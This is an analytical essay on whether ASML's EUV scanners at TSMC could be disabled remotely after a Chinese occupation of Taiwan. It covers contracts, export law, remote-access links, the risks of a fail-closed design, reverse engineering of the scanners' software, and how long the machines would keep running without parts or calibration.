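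ASML would have these reasons to stay silent whether or not the shut-off exists, and officials would have their own reasons to hint at one either way. Wu's remark and ASML's refusals to comment are therefore weak evidence for or against it. TSMC can find out more easily than the public, because the buyer of a scanner can ask ASML to state in the purchase contract whether the machine has a shut-off.

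## Contracts, software licences and export law

TSMC's contracts for its EUV scanners are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they permit a remote shut-off. ASML discloses little about any of its sales contracts. The *General terms and conditions* on its website cover its purchases from suppliers, not its sales. After Hong Kong's listing rules required SMIC to disclose an agreement to buy DUV machines from ASML, ASML issued a press release about it. *Clarification on SMIC volume purchasing agreement* (ASML, 2021) gives the contract's dates and the value of a year's orders ($1.2 billion) but none of the terms.

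One ASML sales document is public because a small American chipmaker, Akoustis, filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. ASML's *Price Quotation* (2019) offers Akoustis a refurbished PAS 5500 stepper, a simpler forerunner of the scanner, from a family that ASML introduced in the early 1990s. The filing blacks out the prices but includes ASML's standard terms of sale. These terms show what ASML asks for by default, but TSMC has surely negotiated its own, and an EUV contract may contain clauses that a contract for an old stepper would not.

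### What the buyer owns and what it only licenses

The buyer owns the machine once it has paid for it. In Asia and Europe, ASML keeps title until then, solely to recover the machine if the buyer defaults.

The software always remains the property of ASML or its suppliers. The buyer gets a licence that, according to the quotation, permits use of the software "and therefore the use of the entire system". The licence is paid-up, so the buyer owes no further fees. It is valid for one site, the buyer cannot transfer it, and ASML can revoke it only if the buyer defaults. The buyer may make backup copies but may not reverse-engineer the software, except where the law overrides that ban.

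If Beijing confiscated TSMC's fabs and gave them to a Chinese company, that company would have no licence under terms like these. But an occupier could instead leave TSMC as the legal owner and replace its board. The licensee and the site would then be unchanged, and ASML might have to wait for a missed payment or other default before it could revoke the licence.

The scanner would keep running with or without the licence, because a licence in this sense is a legal permission. A user who lost it could be sued, and for machines outside the United States a Rotterdam court would hear the case under Dutch law. The risk of a lawsuit would probably not deter a government that had just taken the fab by force.

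A licence key, by contrast, is data that the software checks before it performs a function. ASML does use keys. One lets the Akoustis stepper handle wafers up to 1,000 micrometres thick instead of 600, and another, which the customer orders separately for each machine, enables software that measures focus. ASML could probably make the whole machine, not just paid options, depend on a key without much engineering. The quotation contains no sign that it did so on this stepper, since it mentions no key for basic operation and no expiry date for the operating licence.

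ASML's terms do provide for software licences that run for a fixed period, and they mention "time-based usage" of computational lithography, the software chipmakers use to prepare their masks. The public contract does not establish whether an EUV scanner needs a key that expires, or how it would behave if it could not renew the key offline.

### What ASML may do to a customer

If a customer does not pay, ASML's terms allow it to charge interest of 1.5 percent a month, suspend service and all other business with the customer, and repossess the machine. They do not mention disabling the machine remotely. A right to do so would fit among these remedies, so its absence is some evidence that ASML did not ordinarily reserve one. This is weak evidence about EUV scanners, and weaker evidence about any private understanding with TSMC or the Dutch government.

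The terms do require the customer to let ASML collect data from the machine remotely and automatically for as long as the customer owns or operates it. The data can include process settings, conditions around the machine and its connections to other equipment. ASML may use them for purposes such as maintenance, fault-finding, tuning and product development, and must treat them as the customer's confidential information. If TSMC agreed to similar terms, they would be the contractual basis for the monitoring that ASML described to Washington in 2026.

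### Joint service contracts

Once the warranty ends, separate service terms apply, and these are not public either. Service and upgrades brought ASML about €8.2 billion in 2025.

The stepper's warranty terms give some idea of how much control ASML keeps. The extended warranty includes monthly and quarterly maintenance, telephone support and a response within 24 hours. It does not cover failures caused by anyone else's attempt to repair or modify the machine without ASML's written permission. ASML also keeps the parts it replaces under warranty, so the customer does not accumulate worn parts to refurbish or copy.

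A joint service contract gives the customer a larger role in maintenance. The only public description seems to be one sentence in Bloomberg's 2024 story, which Taipei Times reprinted. Certain customers do some of the routine maintenance themselves, and the arrangement allows clients such as TSMC "to access their own machines' system". The story does not list the tasks, but presumably the customer handles frequent, predictable work and ASML keeps the repairs that need specialised tools or knowledge of the design.

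The word "system" is just as vague. It could mean the screens where engineers read error reports, or much deeper control of the machine. The wording implies that a customer without such a contract cannot access some part of a machine it owns. TSMC's engineers could use their access to keep a scanner running under occupation, or to disable it more thoroughly than someone who can only cut the power. If ASML issues the accounts or passwords, it might also be able to revoke them, but no public information shows who controls them.

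ASML warns investors that it could lose service revenue if customers do more of the work themselves or hire other firms, so it evidently considers both possible for at least some of its installed machines. But the warning covers all its machines, and an old stepper is much easier to maintain independently than an EUV scanner.

### How export law would end support

ASML needs government permission to sell and support many of its machines. The main law is the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which governs exports of goods with both civil and military uses. *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (Dassen and Klever, 2024), a set of parliamentary questions with the Dutch trade minister's answers, explains that the controls also apply to the specially designed parts, software and technology that ASML exports to service a machine. The Netherlands introduced a licence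 requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment on 1 September 2023 and extended it to older lithography machines a year later.

The minister stressed that the measure is country-neutral. It therefore already applies to exports to Taiwan, and The Hague would not need a new law to cut off a captured fab. If Beijing took control of one, lawful support would probably end in these steps:

1. ASML stops shipping. Dutch officials assess each application by the goods, their declared use and the end user. A fab under Chinese control would be a different end user in substance, even if the name on the door was still TSMC's, and ASML would be reckless to keep using a licence granted for the old one.
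2. The Hague suspends or refuses licences. This blocks specially designed parts and software. It also blocks much remote help, because EU law treats sending controlled technology electronically as an export. German suppliers such as Zeiss are subject to the same regulation, so an occupier could not simply order the optics from them.
3. Washington extends its own restrictions. ASML makes parts of its machines in California and Connecticut, and American controls follow US-made items after they leave the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover goods made abroad with American technology or software.
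4. American staff stop helping. The United States already limits what "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, may do to support advanced chip fabs in China, even with equipment made elsewhere.

Some of the American restrictions would not apply automatically. ASML describes the limits on US persons as covering fabs in China, so Washington would probably have to extend them to occupied Taiwan. It could also put the captured fabs on its Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Affiliates Rule, which Washington suspended until 10 November 2026 under a trade agreement with China, would extend the list to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. If the rule was in force at the time, it could cover a fab that Beijing handed to a listed Chinese firm.

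None of these steps would stop a scanner already running. Parts in ASML's Taiwanese warehouses have already left Europe. The law can forbid ASML to hand them over, but soldiers could still take them. Components not specially designed for a scanner may not need a licence.

Export law makes the threat of service withdrawal more credible, because ASML would need government permission to keep supporting captured machines. But the Dutch minister pointed out that export control is not an export ban, and a severe enough chip shortage might persuade the Dutch and US governments to license some support for an occupied fab.

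### Who could order a shut-off

No public document names anyone who has the authority to order a remote shut-off. TSMC has the clearest right to stop the scanners because it owns them. For the Akoustis stepper, ASML offered an interface through which the fab's central computer can halt processing and perform "numerous remote control functions". TSMC's EUV scanners probably have something similar, in which case a manager with access to the central computer could stop them without ASML's help. Bloomberg's sources may have meant only this when they included TSMC among the companies with ways to disable the machines.

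TSMC could also agree in advance to let ASML stop the scanners during an invasion. That would give ASML a sound legal basis, at least until an occupier took over TSMC's management and withdrew the consent. ASML would then have to decide whether the withdrawal was valid.

ASML would be in a poor legal position if it disabled a machine without TSMC's consent or a government order. A customer that pays its bills has not defaulted, and deliberately stopping its machine could be a breach of contract, or a crime if a court saw it as sabotage of someone else's computer system. ASML also prefers to leave such judgements to governments. ASML (2025) told Nieuwsuur, a Dutch television programme, that it applies for export licences and the Dutch state decides, and that national security is a responsibility of governments.

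The Dutch government has jurisdiction over ASML's headquarters, but export law lets it forbid a delivery, not order a company to disable a machine abroad. For that it would need another power, probably an emergency one. It set a partial precedent in 2025, when it used a Cold War emergency law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. That law exists to keep goods available, so it would be difficult to apply to a shut-off.

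Washington would have to rely mainly on pressure. Its export rules also restrict what companies may supply, and would not by themselves compel a Dutch firm to send a command to disable the machines. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*, told parliament in May that the Dutch cabinet objects to American law applying in the Netherlands at all. In July Sjoerdsma added that Dutch authorities decide on export enforcement under Dutch law. An American president who wanted the scanners stopped would therefore probably have to ask the Dutch government, or persuade ASML directly by reminding it how much it depends on its American factories and suppliers.

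Taiwan's government has a more direct claim, because the fabs are on its territory and governments at war commonly take control of private property. It could give orders to TSMC and to ASML's staff on the island, but it would have little power over engineers in the Netherlands. If it ordered the machines disabled, this would therefore most likely be done on site or by a command from TSMC's own network.

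### The cost of a mistaken order

If a false alarm stopped a hundred scanners for one day, the downtime would cost about €290 million. This assumes €2,000 a minute for each scanner, a cautious reading of the "thousands" in ASML's *Customer support*, and excludes any damage from an abrupt halt and the time needed to bring the machines back within tolerance.

Under ASML's standard terms, TSMC could recover very little of its losses from a shut-off. The terms exclude claims for lost production and profits, and cap all other damages at the price of the equipment or service concerned. But Dutch courts generally do not let a company rely on such a clause when it caused the harm on purpose, and a shut-off is deliberate even if the reason for it turns out to be wrong. The cap would not bind TSMC's customers, who have no contract with ASML, but they would struggle to show that ASML owed them anything.

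Withholding parts is legally much safer for ASML than sending a command to stop a machine. Its standard terms excuse failures to deliver caused by war, embargoes or government acts, but stopping a machine by command is not a failure to deliver. The Dutch government has avoided saying how far this protection goes. Members of parliament asked in May and June 2026 whether an American ban on servicing machines in China, part of the proposed MATCH Act, would force ASML into breach of contract or expose it to claims. Sjoerdsma gave no direct answer either time.

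ASML tells investors that it could face civil or criminal liability even if it passed on malware by accident. It would have a harder time defending code it sent on purpose. Its lawyers would presumably insist on TSMC's consent or a written government order before anyone sent a command. Unless the parties had arranged this beforehand, they would have to obtain it in the first hours of a war.

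## How a scanner is connected, and what cutting the connection would do

Even an authorised shut-off order would need a way to reach the scanners. ASML seems never to have published a network diagram of an EUV machine at TSMC. But one of its engineers described the company's remote link at a conference in December 2025, and the firm that runs the link has explained how it works.

### Four paths into the machine

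TSMC uses the first path, the fab's own control system, all day. A TSMC plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*, too many to direct by hand, so software assigns the work. A scanner receives instructions through an industry-standard interface, which ASML also uses to test new scanner software. TSMC controls whether this path is open and can extend it beyond the site. A TSMC executive said that during the pandemic only equipment engineers had to be in the building, while others could oversee operations from Taiwan or even the United States. A stop command from TSMC's central computer might therefore also work from another city.

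Diagnostic data takes a different route. ASML has used a service called secureWISE for all its equipment since 2005, according to Gerhardt's 2025 conference talk, *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*. Scheduled jobs copy files from the machines, and ASML monitors their performance around the clock. The volume of machine data has tripled in ten years. PDF Solutions, the Californian company that now owns secureWISE, installs a server in each fab that checks who is connecting and what they may do, and keeps a log. The server connects to a private network with hubs in New York, London and Taiwan, according to *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment secureWISE*, a data sheet from Telit, the previous owner.

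These companies do not name TSMC as a user. But when PDF Solutions (2025) announced its purchase of secureWISE, it said the system was in over 90 percent of the world's fabs for 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for advanced chips. TSMC's scanners very probably connect through secureWISE or a similar system.

ASML's engineers can also open a remote session over this link. Gerhardt lists viewing a machine's screen, controlling it "upon operator approval", and sending "authorized commands to equipment". Of the publicly documented capabilities, the last comes closest to a remote shut-off, but Gerhardt does not specify which commands ASML can send, who authorises them, or whether they can stop an EUV scanner.

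Software updates pass through the same server, which scans them for viruses first. The scan would probably miss a shut-off written by ASML, because the code would look like the rest of ASML's software.

| Path | What it carries | Who opens it | Who can close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fab control system | Jobs, settings, orders to start or stop | TSMC | TSMC |
| Diagnostic export | Logs and performance data | TSMC grants access; ASML schedules transfers | TSMC, ASML or the network's operator |
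| Remote session | Screen view, screen control, commands | ASML, with permission from the fab | TSMC, ASML or the network's operator |
| Software update | New or corrected software | ASML supplies it; the fab lets it in | TSMC, by refusing it; ASML, by withholding it |

The fab's administrators can restrict remote access to each machine separately, according to PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*. ASML could therefore use the link to stop a scanner only while TSMC, or whoever controlled the fab, allowed the connection. Any code ASML had planted earlier could still stop the scanner after the connection was cut.

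PDF Solutions' role also gives the US government some leverage, because it could order the American company to disconnect a captured fab. Disconnecting the fab would deprive the occupier of remote help but would also block a remote shut-off command, so anyone planning to do both would have to send the command first.

### Why chipmakers kept cameras out

Chipmakers accepted this data link long before they accepted a camera. ASML started looking for a way to connect remotely in 1999 and introduced secureWISE to customers in 2005 or 2006, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a profile of an ASML support specialist by the industry association SEMI. But because chipmakers feared for their trade secrets, ASML's engineers could not take even a phone or a computer into a customer's cleanroom, ASML's head of customer support told Microsoft.

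The pandemic changed this within weeks. ASML's experts could no longer fly to customers, so on 20 March 2020 they guided a complete service job through a headset camera worn by an engineer on site (Wolff Zatezalo, *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*, 2020). GlobalFoundries was the first chipmaker to allow the cameras. By July ASML had extended the service to more than 60 customers, according to Electronics360's *Using augmented reality to install and support semiconductor equipment* (2020). TSMC adopted similar technology to let its own customers inspect production lines through a headset.

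*Pandemic accelerates ASML's adoption of AR* (van Gerven, 2020) describes one of these repairs, on an EUV scanner in Taiwan. The team installing it could not explain a pressure problem, and quarantine would have kept an expert from starting work for at least two weeks. The expert stayed in San Diego, watched through a local engineer's headset and talked the engineer through the repair.

During the repair, ASML had its data link, but someone still had to look inside the machine and fix it by hand. Thomas Weinlandt, who led the headset work at ASML, told Electronics360 that "there are certain actions you still can't perform remotely". Stopping a machine is much easier than repairing one, so the need for hands-on repair is not evidence against a remote shut-off. But an occupier who cut the link would lose access to ASML's best troubleshooters and have to manage with the people on site.

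A chipmaker cautious enough to ban phones from its cleanroom would presumably want to know what ASML's software can do to a €200 million machine. TSMC may therefore know about any remote shut-off and have agreed to it. But it may also have concentrated on preventing leaks of its secrets and paid less attention to commands sent to the machine.

### The virus that stopped TSMC's tools in 2018

On the evening of 3 August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Staff had made a mistake while installing a new tool, which they did not know was infected. The virus spread once they connected the tool to the company's network, TSMC (2018) explained two days later. TSMC later acknowledged in its annual report that its firewalls had failed to contain it. According to SecurityWeek, the virus was a variant of WannaCry, ransomware that had infected more than 200,000 users worldwide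 the year before.

TSMC had recovered about 80 percent of the affected tools by the afternoon of 5 August and expected to finish the next day. It first estimated the damage at three percent of the quarter's revenue and later lowered that to two percent. The final loss was NT$2,596 million, or US$85 million.

The outbreak shows that many of TSMC's tools shared a network in 2018, and that software alone could stop them across several fabs. TSMC did not specify which kinds of tools it lost, so EUV scanners may not have been among them. It had most of the tools running again in under two days, with its staff at work and its suppliers available to help. A shut-off that only disrupted software might be no harder for an occupier to fix, if the same staff and suppliers cooperated.

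TSMC has since made it harder for malware to spread by strengthening the barriers between tools and between fabs, and by installing a system that blocks unprotected new tools. It also led work on an industry standard, SEMI E187, which it dates to December 2021. The standard covers a tool's operating system, network security, device protection, and monitoring and auditing. Since 2023 TSMC has required compliance in its purchase contracts and checks it before a new tool enters a fab. A companion standard covers malware scans before shipment, file transfers and maintenance patches, according to Cimetrix's *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards*, written when both were drafts. Japan's 2025 guidelines for fabs align with the two standards, according to Electronic Design's *How to Secure a Semiconductor Fab*.

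These rules target malware and intruders, so a tool could probably comply with them and still contain a shut-off that its maker built in. The monitoring might record a shut-off command, but by then the scanner would have stopped.

### What happens when someone cuts the cable

An invader could cut the cable to the fab in minutes, which would block any command that had not yet arrived. ASML and the governments involved would therefore have to decide before the invasion reached the fab, perhaps before they were sure it was an invasion.

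A fail-closed design avoids this problem because the scanner stops unless someone renews its permission. Suppose every scanner contacts ASML each night, and each contact authorises it to run for another 30 days. If an invader took the fab and cut the connection just after a renewal, the scanner would run for about 30 more days and then stop. Nobody has published evidence that such a timer exists.

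- Day 0: Nothing happens. The scanner prints as before, and ASML can no longer send it a command or shorten its authorisation.
- Day 10: The scanner still prints, with 20 days left. At its specified 220 wafers an hour it could have exposed up to 52,800 wafers since the cut, counting a wafer again each time it returns for another layer. If the cause was only a broken cable and engineers have repaired it, the scanner renews its permission and nobody has lost any production.
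- Day 31: The authorisation has lapsed and the scanner will not start another wafer. All the others that lost contact on the same night have stopped too.

Those 30 days would help the occupier less than one might expect from the number of exposures, because chips take months to make. The occupier could finish wafers that were already far along on day 0, but few, if any, that were still blank. The time might be more useful for finding and removing the timer.

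A fail-closed design could also hurt TSMC. If China blockaded Taiwan and cut its cables without landing troops, TSMC would still hold its fabs, but its scanners would stop working on day 31 unless ASML could get new authorisations to them by satellite or courier.

A shorter renewal period would leave an occupier less time, but ordinary faults would cost the owner more. PDF Solutions gives its server's availability as 99.904 percent, or about 8.4 hours of downtime a year. If a scanner stopped whenever the server was down, and each minute cost €2,000, the owner would lose about €1 million a year per scanner, or €100 million for a hundred. These figures exclude the time needed to restart the scanners.

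ASML itself once had a global IT outage that disrupted its cleanrooms and its communication with suppliers, according to TweakTown's *EUV lithography machine leader ASML struck by IT outage*. If scanners had needed constant contact with ASML, fabs around the world would have stopped at the same time, which would have been much bigger news than the disruption at ASML.

The public evidence therefore favours a scanner that keeps running without contact (a fail-open design). The evidence is strong against a scanner that stops within hours of losing its connection, since ordinary outages would have exposed that by now. ASML's claim that it can detect lost connectivity is also evidence against such a design. The evidence against a timer of 30 days or more is weak, because a scanner with that timer would also keep running through short outages. The main reason to doubt a long timer is that nobody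 has reported one. Bloomberg's sources described a shut-off that works through servicing and updates, which sounds more like a command or planted code than a permission that lapses.

### Changing the scanner's software

If software had stopped a scanner, or was about to, the occupier's engineers could try to change the software. How hard this would be depends on whether they only had to remove one check from working software or had to replace erased software.

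A lithography machine's control software has more than 35 million lines of code, about twice as many as the core of the Linux operating system, according to *Photolithography Control System* by Zhang and Huang (2024), who work at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai. They describe lithography machines in general, so the figure for an EUV scanner may differ. The code runs on dozens of networked processors of several types, which use different operating systems and programming languages. Some control loops repeat every 20 microseconds. Where software would be too slow, the designers build the logic into programmable chips, so an engineer would have to reconstruct circuitry as well as code.

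Even the people who build these machines do not fully understand how the parts behave together. Zhang and Huang write that nobody can yet model a complete control system, only pieces of it, and that combining the pieces brings "considerable surprises". Engineers test the whole system intensively to find out whether it works.

Removing one check would be much less work than rewriting all this. The engineers would have to find the check, change it without disturbing anything else, and get the machine to accept the altered software. Many modern devices verify that their software comes from the manufacturer, and if the scanner does this, the last step could be the hardest. If the software were erased, the engineers might not have to rewrite it either, because TSMC may well keep backup copies, which ASML's standard terms for an older machine allow.

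AI has recently made one part of this, decompilation, much easier. Decompilation means reconstructing source code from a finished program, and for a moderately sized video game it used to take a group of volunteers years. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced its closure in October 2026, because people with AI models such as GPT-6 Astra were finishing such projects so fast that they had broken up its community.

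Games suit AI because a computer can check the result. Willison (2025) explains in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that in "matching" decompilation, the reconstructed source has to compile into exactly the same machine code as the original, down to the order of the instructions. An AI system can therefore check each attempt and try again without asking anyone. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) uses this kind of repeated feedback. It also requires the reconstructed code to behave like the original, since readable code is of little use if it does something else.

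Much of this would apply to a scanner. Anyone with a copy of its software could run the matching test on an ordinary computer, though they would need the right compiler for each type of processor, and the programmable chips would need other methods. The amount of code is less of an obstacle to AI systems working in parallel than it was to a team of volunteers. So reading the software and finding a hidden shut-off is probably much easier with AI than it was when Bloomberg published its story.

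Once the engineers change the program, matching the original is no longer a sufficient test, because the new version is supposed to differ. They then have to test what it does. ASML can do much of this testing without a scanner. ASML says it runs its real product software in simulators, together with a "virtual fab" that stands in for a customer's control system, and can imitate a whole fab's machines in the cloud. An occupier would have to obtain or build simulators good enough to predict effects such as the heating of the optics.

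Someone eventually has to test the software on a real machine. ASML's own engineers test models of calibration software by connecting them to a real lithography machine, according to MathWorks (2021), whose software they use. Engineers can check the results by printing a wafer and measuring how well its layers line up, but this is slower than comparing two files, and some errors might appear only after hours of running. A badly controlled wafer stage could also hit something that only ASML or Zeiss can replace. An occupier with a hundred scanners could risk a few of them on experiments, unlike someone with one smuggled machine.

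AI has therefore weakened any shut-off that consists of a single check in the software. It would help engineers less if the shut-off also erased the machine's settings. A scanner relies on huge numbers of "machine constants", stored in configuration files and a database, and at least some of them presumably reflect measurements of that particular machine. Decompiling the program cannot recover those measurements, so without a backup the engineers would have to repeat them.

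### The shut-off as a target for attackers

A shut-off would also be valuable to criminals and hostile governments. WannaCry cost TSMC US$85 million, although nobody seems to have aimed it at chip tools. Anyone who gained control of a command that stops every EUV scanner in Taiwan could do far more damage, or demand a ransom for not using it. China could use it to pressure Taiwan in peacetime. A disgruntled employee with the right access could also misuse it. According to Telit's *Book a One-Hour Consultation for Your Semiconductor or Factory Remote Connectivity Solution*, chipmakers already regard each outside connection as a risk to monitor. They might well refuse to add a shut-off to one.

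Defenders of a shut-off could reply that the connection already exists. ASML sends commands and updates over a private network separate from the internet, and PDF Solutions advertises 20 years without a breach. A shut-off could also require approval from two people at ASML and one at TSMC, so one stolen password would not be enough to trigger it.

This reply is only partly convincing. The record comes from the company that sells the service, and a trusted supplier can send something harmful through even a secure network. In 2018 the virus came in with a new tool. A shut-off would also make a break-in more dangerous, because an intruder who today might reach a few machines could stop all of them. Requiring more approvals would reduce that danger but would delay the shut-off order at the start of an invasion, when the connection might last only minutes.

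An attacker could shut down a fail-closed scanner by blocking its renewals, without stealing a shut-off command. But a 30-day period would give the fab a month to notice and arrange another way to renew, so this attack would be much harder to carry through than one that used a stolen command.

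## How long a scanner runs without calibration, parts and service

A captured scanner will eventually stop even without a shut-off command, because it uses up parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. Based on published part lifetimes, some of a hundred scanners with few spares would probably stop working within weeks. An occupier who stripped most of them for parts could keep ten running for many months. Both estimates assume that skilled engineers stay and help.

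### The parts that wear out first

The light source wears fastest. *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020) highlights three influences on how much of the time the source works: laser uptime and the lifetimes of the droplet generator and collector mirror.

The droplet generator melts tin, uses gas pressure to push it through a filter and a fine nozzle, and vibrates the jet so that it breaks up into even droplets, according to Fomenkov's *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (2019), a presentation by an ASML engineer. In 2014 a generator lasted about 100 hours, and by 2019 more than 1,000, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019), an account of another ASML talk. Fomenkov gives a lower figure for 2019, an average run of more than 700 hours, or about 29 days, at customers' sites. Engineers also used to shut the machine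 down to refill the tin, but the NXE:3400C, which ASML introduced in 2019, takes new tin while it runs.

The collector mirror is 65 centimetres across. The hydrogen that shields it carries away much of the tin debris. Single hydrogen atoms also react with tin on the mirror to form a gas that the pumps remove. The hydrogen is only partly effective, according to *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018), because it has to stay thin enough to let the EUV light through. Tin also drips onto the mirror from the chamber walls. When the collector reflects too little light, engineers swap the whole module and clean the old one outside the machine.

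ASML has made collectors last much longer. The first three rows below come from Fomenkov. The last row uses *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, forum moderator Chen's notes on an ASML conference talk, which put the loss at 10 percent after 200 billion pulses.

| Machines | Source power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Days of constant firing to lose 10% | Time to swap the collector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
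| NXE:3300B | 80 watts | 0.6% | 4 | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 watts | 0.4% | 6 | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 watts | 0.15% | 15 | 28 hours |
| In use in 2021, several models | 250 watts | 0.05% | 46 | Under 8 hours on the NXE:3400C |

The column of days assumes 50,000 pulses a second without a pause. A working scanner's laser pauses, for example during repairs, so a collector lasts more calendar days than the column shows. An abstract published by the optics society SPIE describes progress towards a collector life of a trillion pulses, which would be 231 days of constant firing. Collectors at customers' sites lasted a little over 16 billion pulses in 2011, according to slides from that year's EUVL Symposium.

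A scanner can keep running with a worn collector. The owner can slow the stage so that the wafer still receives the same dose of light, according to a reply to Chen's post. With 10 percent less light, each exposure takes about 11 percent longer, and with half the light it takes twice as long. TSMC presumably replaces a collector when the lost output costs more than the swap. An occupier with no replacement would carry on more slowly, so the published lifetimes probably understate how long a collector would remain usable. But drops of tin darken the mirror unevenly, and at some point this would presumably spoil the image.

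The mirrors beyond the collector have to last as long as the scanner. Hydrogen at about 5 pascals, a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, helps keep them clean, according to *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021). The light reflects off each mirror in turn, so if ten mirrors each reflected 1 percent less, the wafer would get almost 10 percent less light. Without a steady supply of very pure hydrogen and working vacuum pumps, an occupier would risk damage that only Zeiss could repair.

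ASML publishes much less about how long the laser, stages, sensors and pumps last. In *EUV Industrialization*, Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023) report thousands of hours of test runs on the laser, droplet generator and source vessel of the NXE:3800E. They also ran the upper part of the machine, which includes the mask stage, through more than 50 million cycles without a problem. If one cycle is one exposure, that is about 99 days of work at full speed (220 wafers an hour, with 96 exposures on each). Since nothing failed in that test, the real lifetime is longer, probably by years. In its *Form 6-K* (2024), which contains investor presentations, ASML says it expects its EUV machines to last more than 20 years with service and upgrades.

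Most of these lifetime figures are five to seven years old, and the newest scanners have a different light source. Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a source of more than 500 watts for the NXE:3800E, with changes to the droplet generator, laser and collector. Its parts may last longer than the older ones, or they may wear out sooner because the source runs at twice the power.

### How often scanners stop even with ASML's help

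Availability, the share of time a machine can process wafers, averaged 64 percent for EUV scanners worldwide at the end of 2018. ASML raised the average to 82 percent a year later, 90 percent by the end of 2022 and 93.5 percent in the third quarter of 2024, and is aiming for 95. Individual scanners ranged from 75 to 95 percent in the second quarter of 2021, according to Chen's notes.

Some of the improvement is in the hardware, so an occupier would benefit from it. The NXE:3400C has doors for reaching the collector and the inside of the source vessel, and it no longer needs anyone to adjust the laser beam by hand. Fomenkov reports that the main repairs to its source take a quarter to a third as long as before, counting diagnosis, access, replacement and recovery. The rest presumably came from experience, much of which belongs to ASML's engineers.

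At 93.5 percent availability, a scanner is out of action for about 24 days a year, and in a fleet of a hundred, six or seven are down at any moment. How long an occupier could keep the fleet running depends on how many of these stoppages the people on site can fix. As an illustration, if each stoppage lasted a day, the fleet would have about 6.5 a day. If local engineers could fix 95 percent of them, the fleet would lose a machine about every three days at first, and half the machines would be out of action after seven months. If they could fix only 80 percent, half would be out of action in under two months.

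This makes the engineers at least as important as the spare parts. TSMC's staff do some of the routine maintenance, but nobody has published the share of faults they can fix without calling ASML.

### A running scanner can still print scrap

For the NXE:3800E, ASML specifies an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better on product wafers. Gilli and colleagues stress that even small deviations in alignment, contamination, temperature or vibration reduce the yield, the share of chips that work.

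Yield losses compound across layers. Suppose a chip has 20 EUV layers and a fault in any one of them ruins it. If each layer comes out right on 99 percent of chips, 82 percent of the finished chips work. At 95 percent per layer, 36 percent do.

Calibration keeps these errors small. In outline, it works like this:

1. The fab exposes a monitor wafer, printing a test pattern on top of a reference layer that is already there. TSMC's staff can do this alone.
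2. An instrument measures how far the two layers are out of line at many points, and whether the image was in focus. ASML sells one called YieldStar, which uses light and can measure before or after etching. The fab's staff operate it, but it needs maintenance too.
3. Software works out which settings would cancel the errors. If the pattern has landed one nanometre too far to the right, for example, the next exposure has to move one nanometre to the left. Real corrections also deal with rotation, stretching and errors that differ from chip to chip. The software runs inside the fab, but ASML writes and updates much of it.
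4. The scanner changes the movements of its stages and the settings of its optics accordingly. It also makes measurements of its own, and can correct the optics and stages for every wafer, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, a product page. On that model a sensor in the wafer stage measures distortions in the optics.
5. The fab exposes and measures another wafer to check the result.

TSMC could probably keep this loop going without outside connections if the software didn't need a licence renewal. It would be more likely to need ASML after replacing a major part, such as a stage or one of the projection mirrors, because each part has its own small errors. Engineers would then need the right tools and reference data, and preferably someone who had done the job before. *Holistic Lithography Solutions and business opportunity* (Pieters, 2024) attributes better overlay to a combination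 of computer models, measurement and scanner optimisation. An occupier could keep using the models already in the fab for existing chips, but a new manufacturing process might need new models.

ASML seems not to have published how fast an EUV scanner drifts without correction. It sells measuring instruments that allow corrections from one wafer to the next, so errors evidently matter over short periods. If a scanner started with an error of 1.0 nanometre and drifted by 0.05 nanometres a day, it would reach the 1.5-nanometre limit on day ten. A fab that lost its calibration loop might therefore have only days or weeks of good production left, even if every part were in perfect condition.

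EUV scanners also have to match DUV scanners, an older type of machine that prints many of the same chip's layers. ASML specifies an overlay of 1.5 nanometres between its newest immersion DUV model and EUV scanners. An occupier would have to keep the DUV scanners calibrated too, though Chinese fabs have plenty of experience with them.

An occupier could accept a lower yield than TSMC could. At 36 percent instead of 82, it would need a little more than twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. The expense would ruin a commercial chipmaker's margins, but a government that wanted processors for its own AI systems or weapons might pay for the extra wafers.

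### Stripping some scanners to run the others

Armies and airlines keep old aircraft flying by taking parts from the ones they have grounded, and an occupier could do the same with scanners. Suppose there are N machines and S spare copies of a part that lasts L days. Each spare provides L days of use. The copies already in machines are at different stages of wear, so on average each has L/2 days left. If only M machines run, and engineers move parts between machines as needed, they can run for about:

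(S + N/2) × L / M days

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a fab has 20 machines and 10 spares of a part that lasts 90 days. If the installed parts are half worn on average, the installed parts and spares together have 1,800 days of use left, equal to 20 new parts. That is enough to run all 20 machines for 90 days, or 5 of them for 360 days.

For Taiwan, N is at least 100, based on Baazil and Koc's figure of more than a hundred EUV machines. L comes from the published lifetimes. The number of spares in Taiwan is not public, so the table shows results for no spares and for a guess of 20.

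| Part and lifetime | All 100 run, no spares | All 100 run, 20 spares | 10 run, no spares | 10 run, 20 spares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Droplet generator, 29 days (Fomenkov, 2019) | 15 days | 20 days | 146 days | 204 days |
| Collector, 46 days to lose 10% (Chen, 2021) | 23 days | 32 days | 231 days | 324 days |
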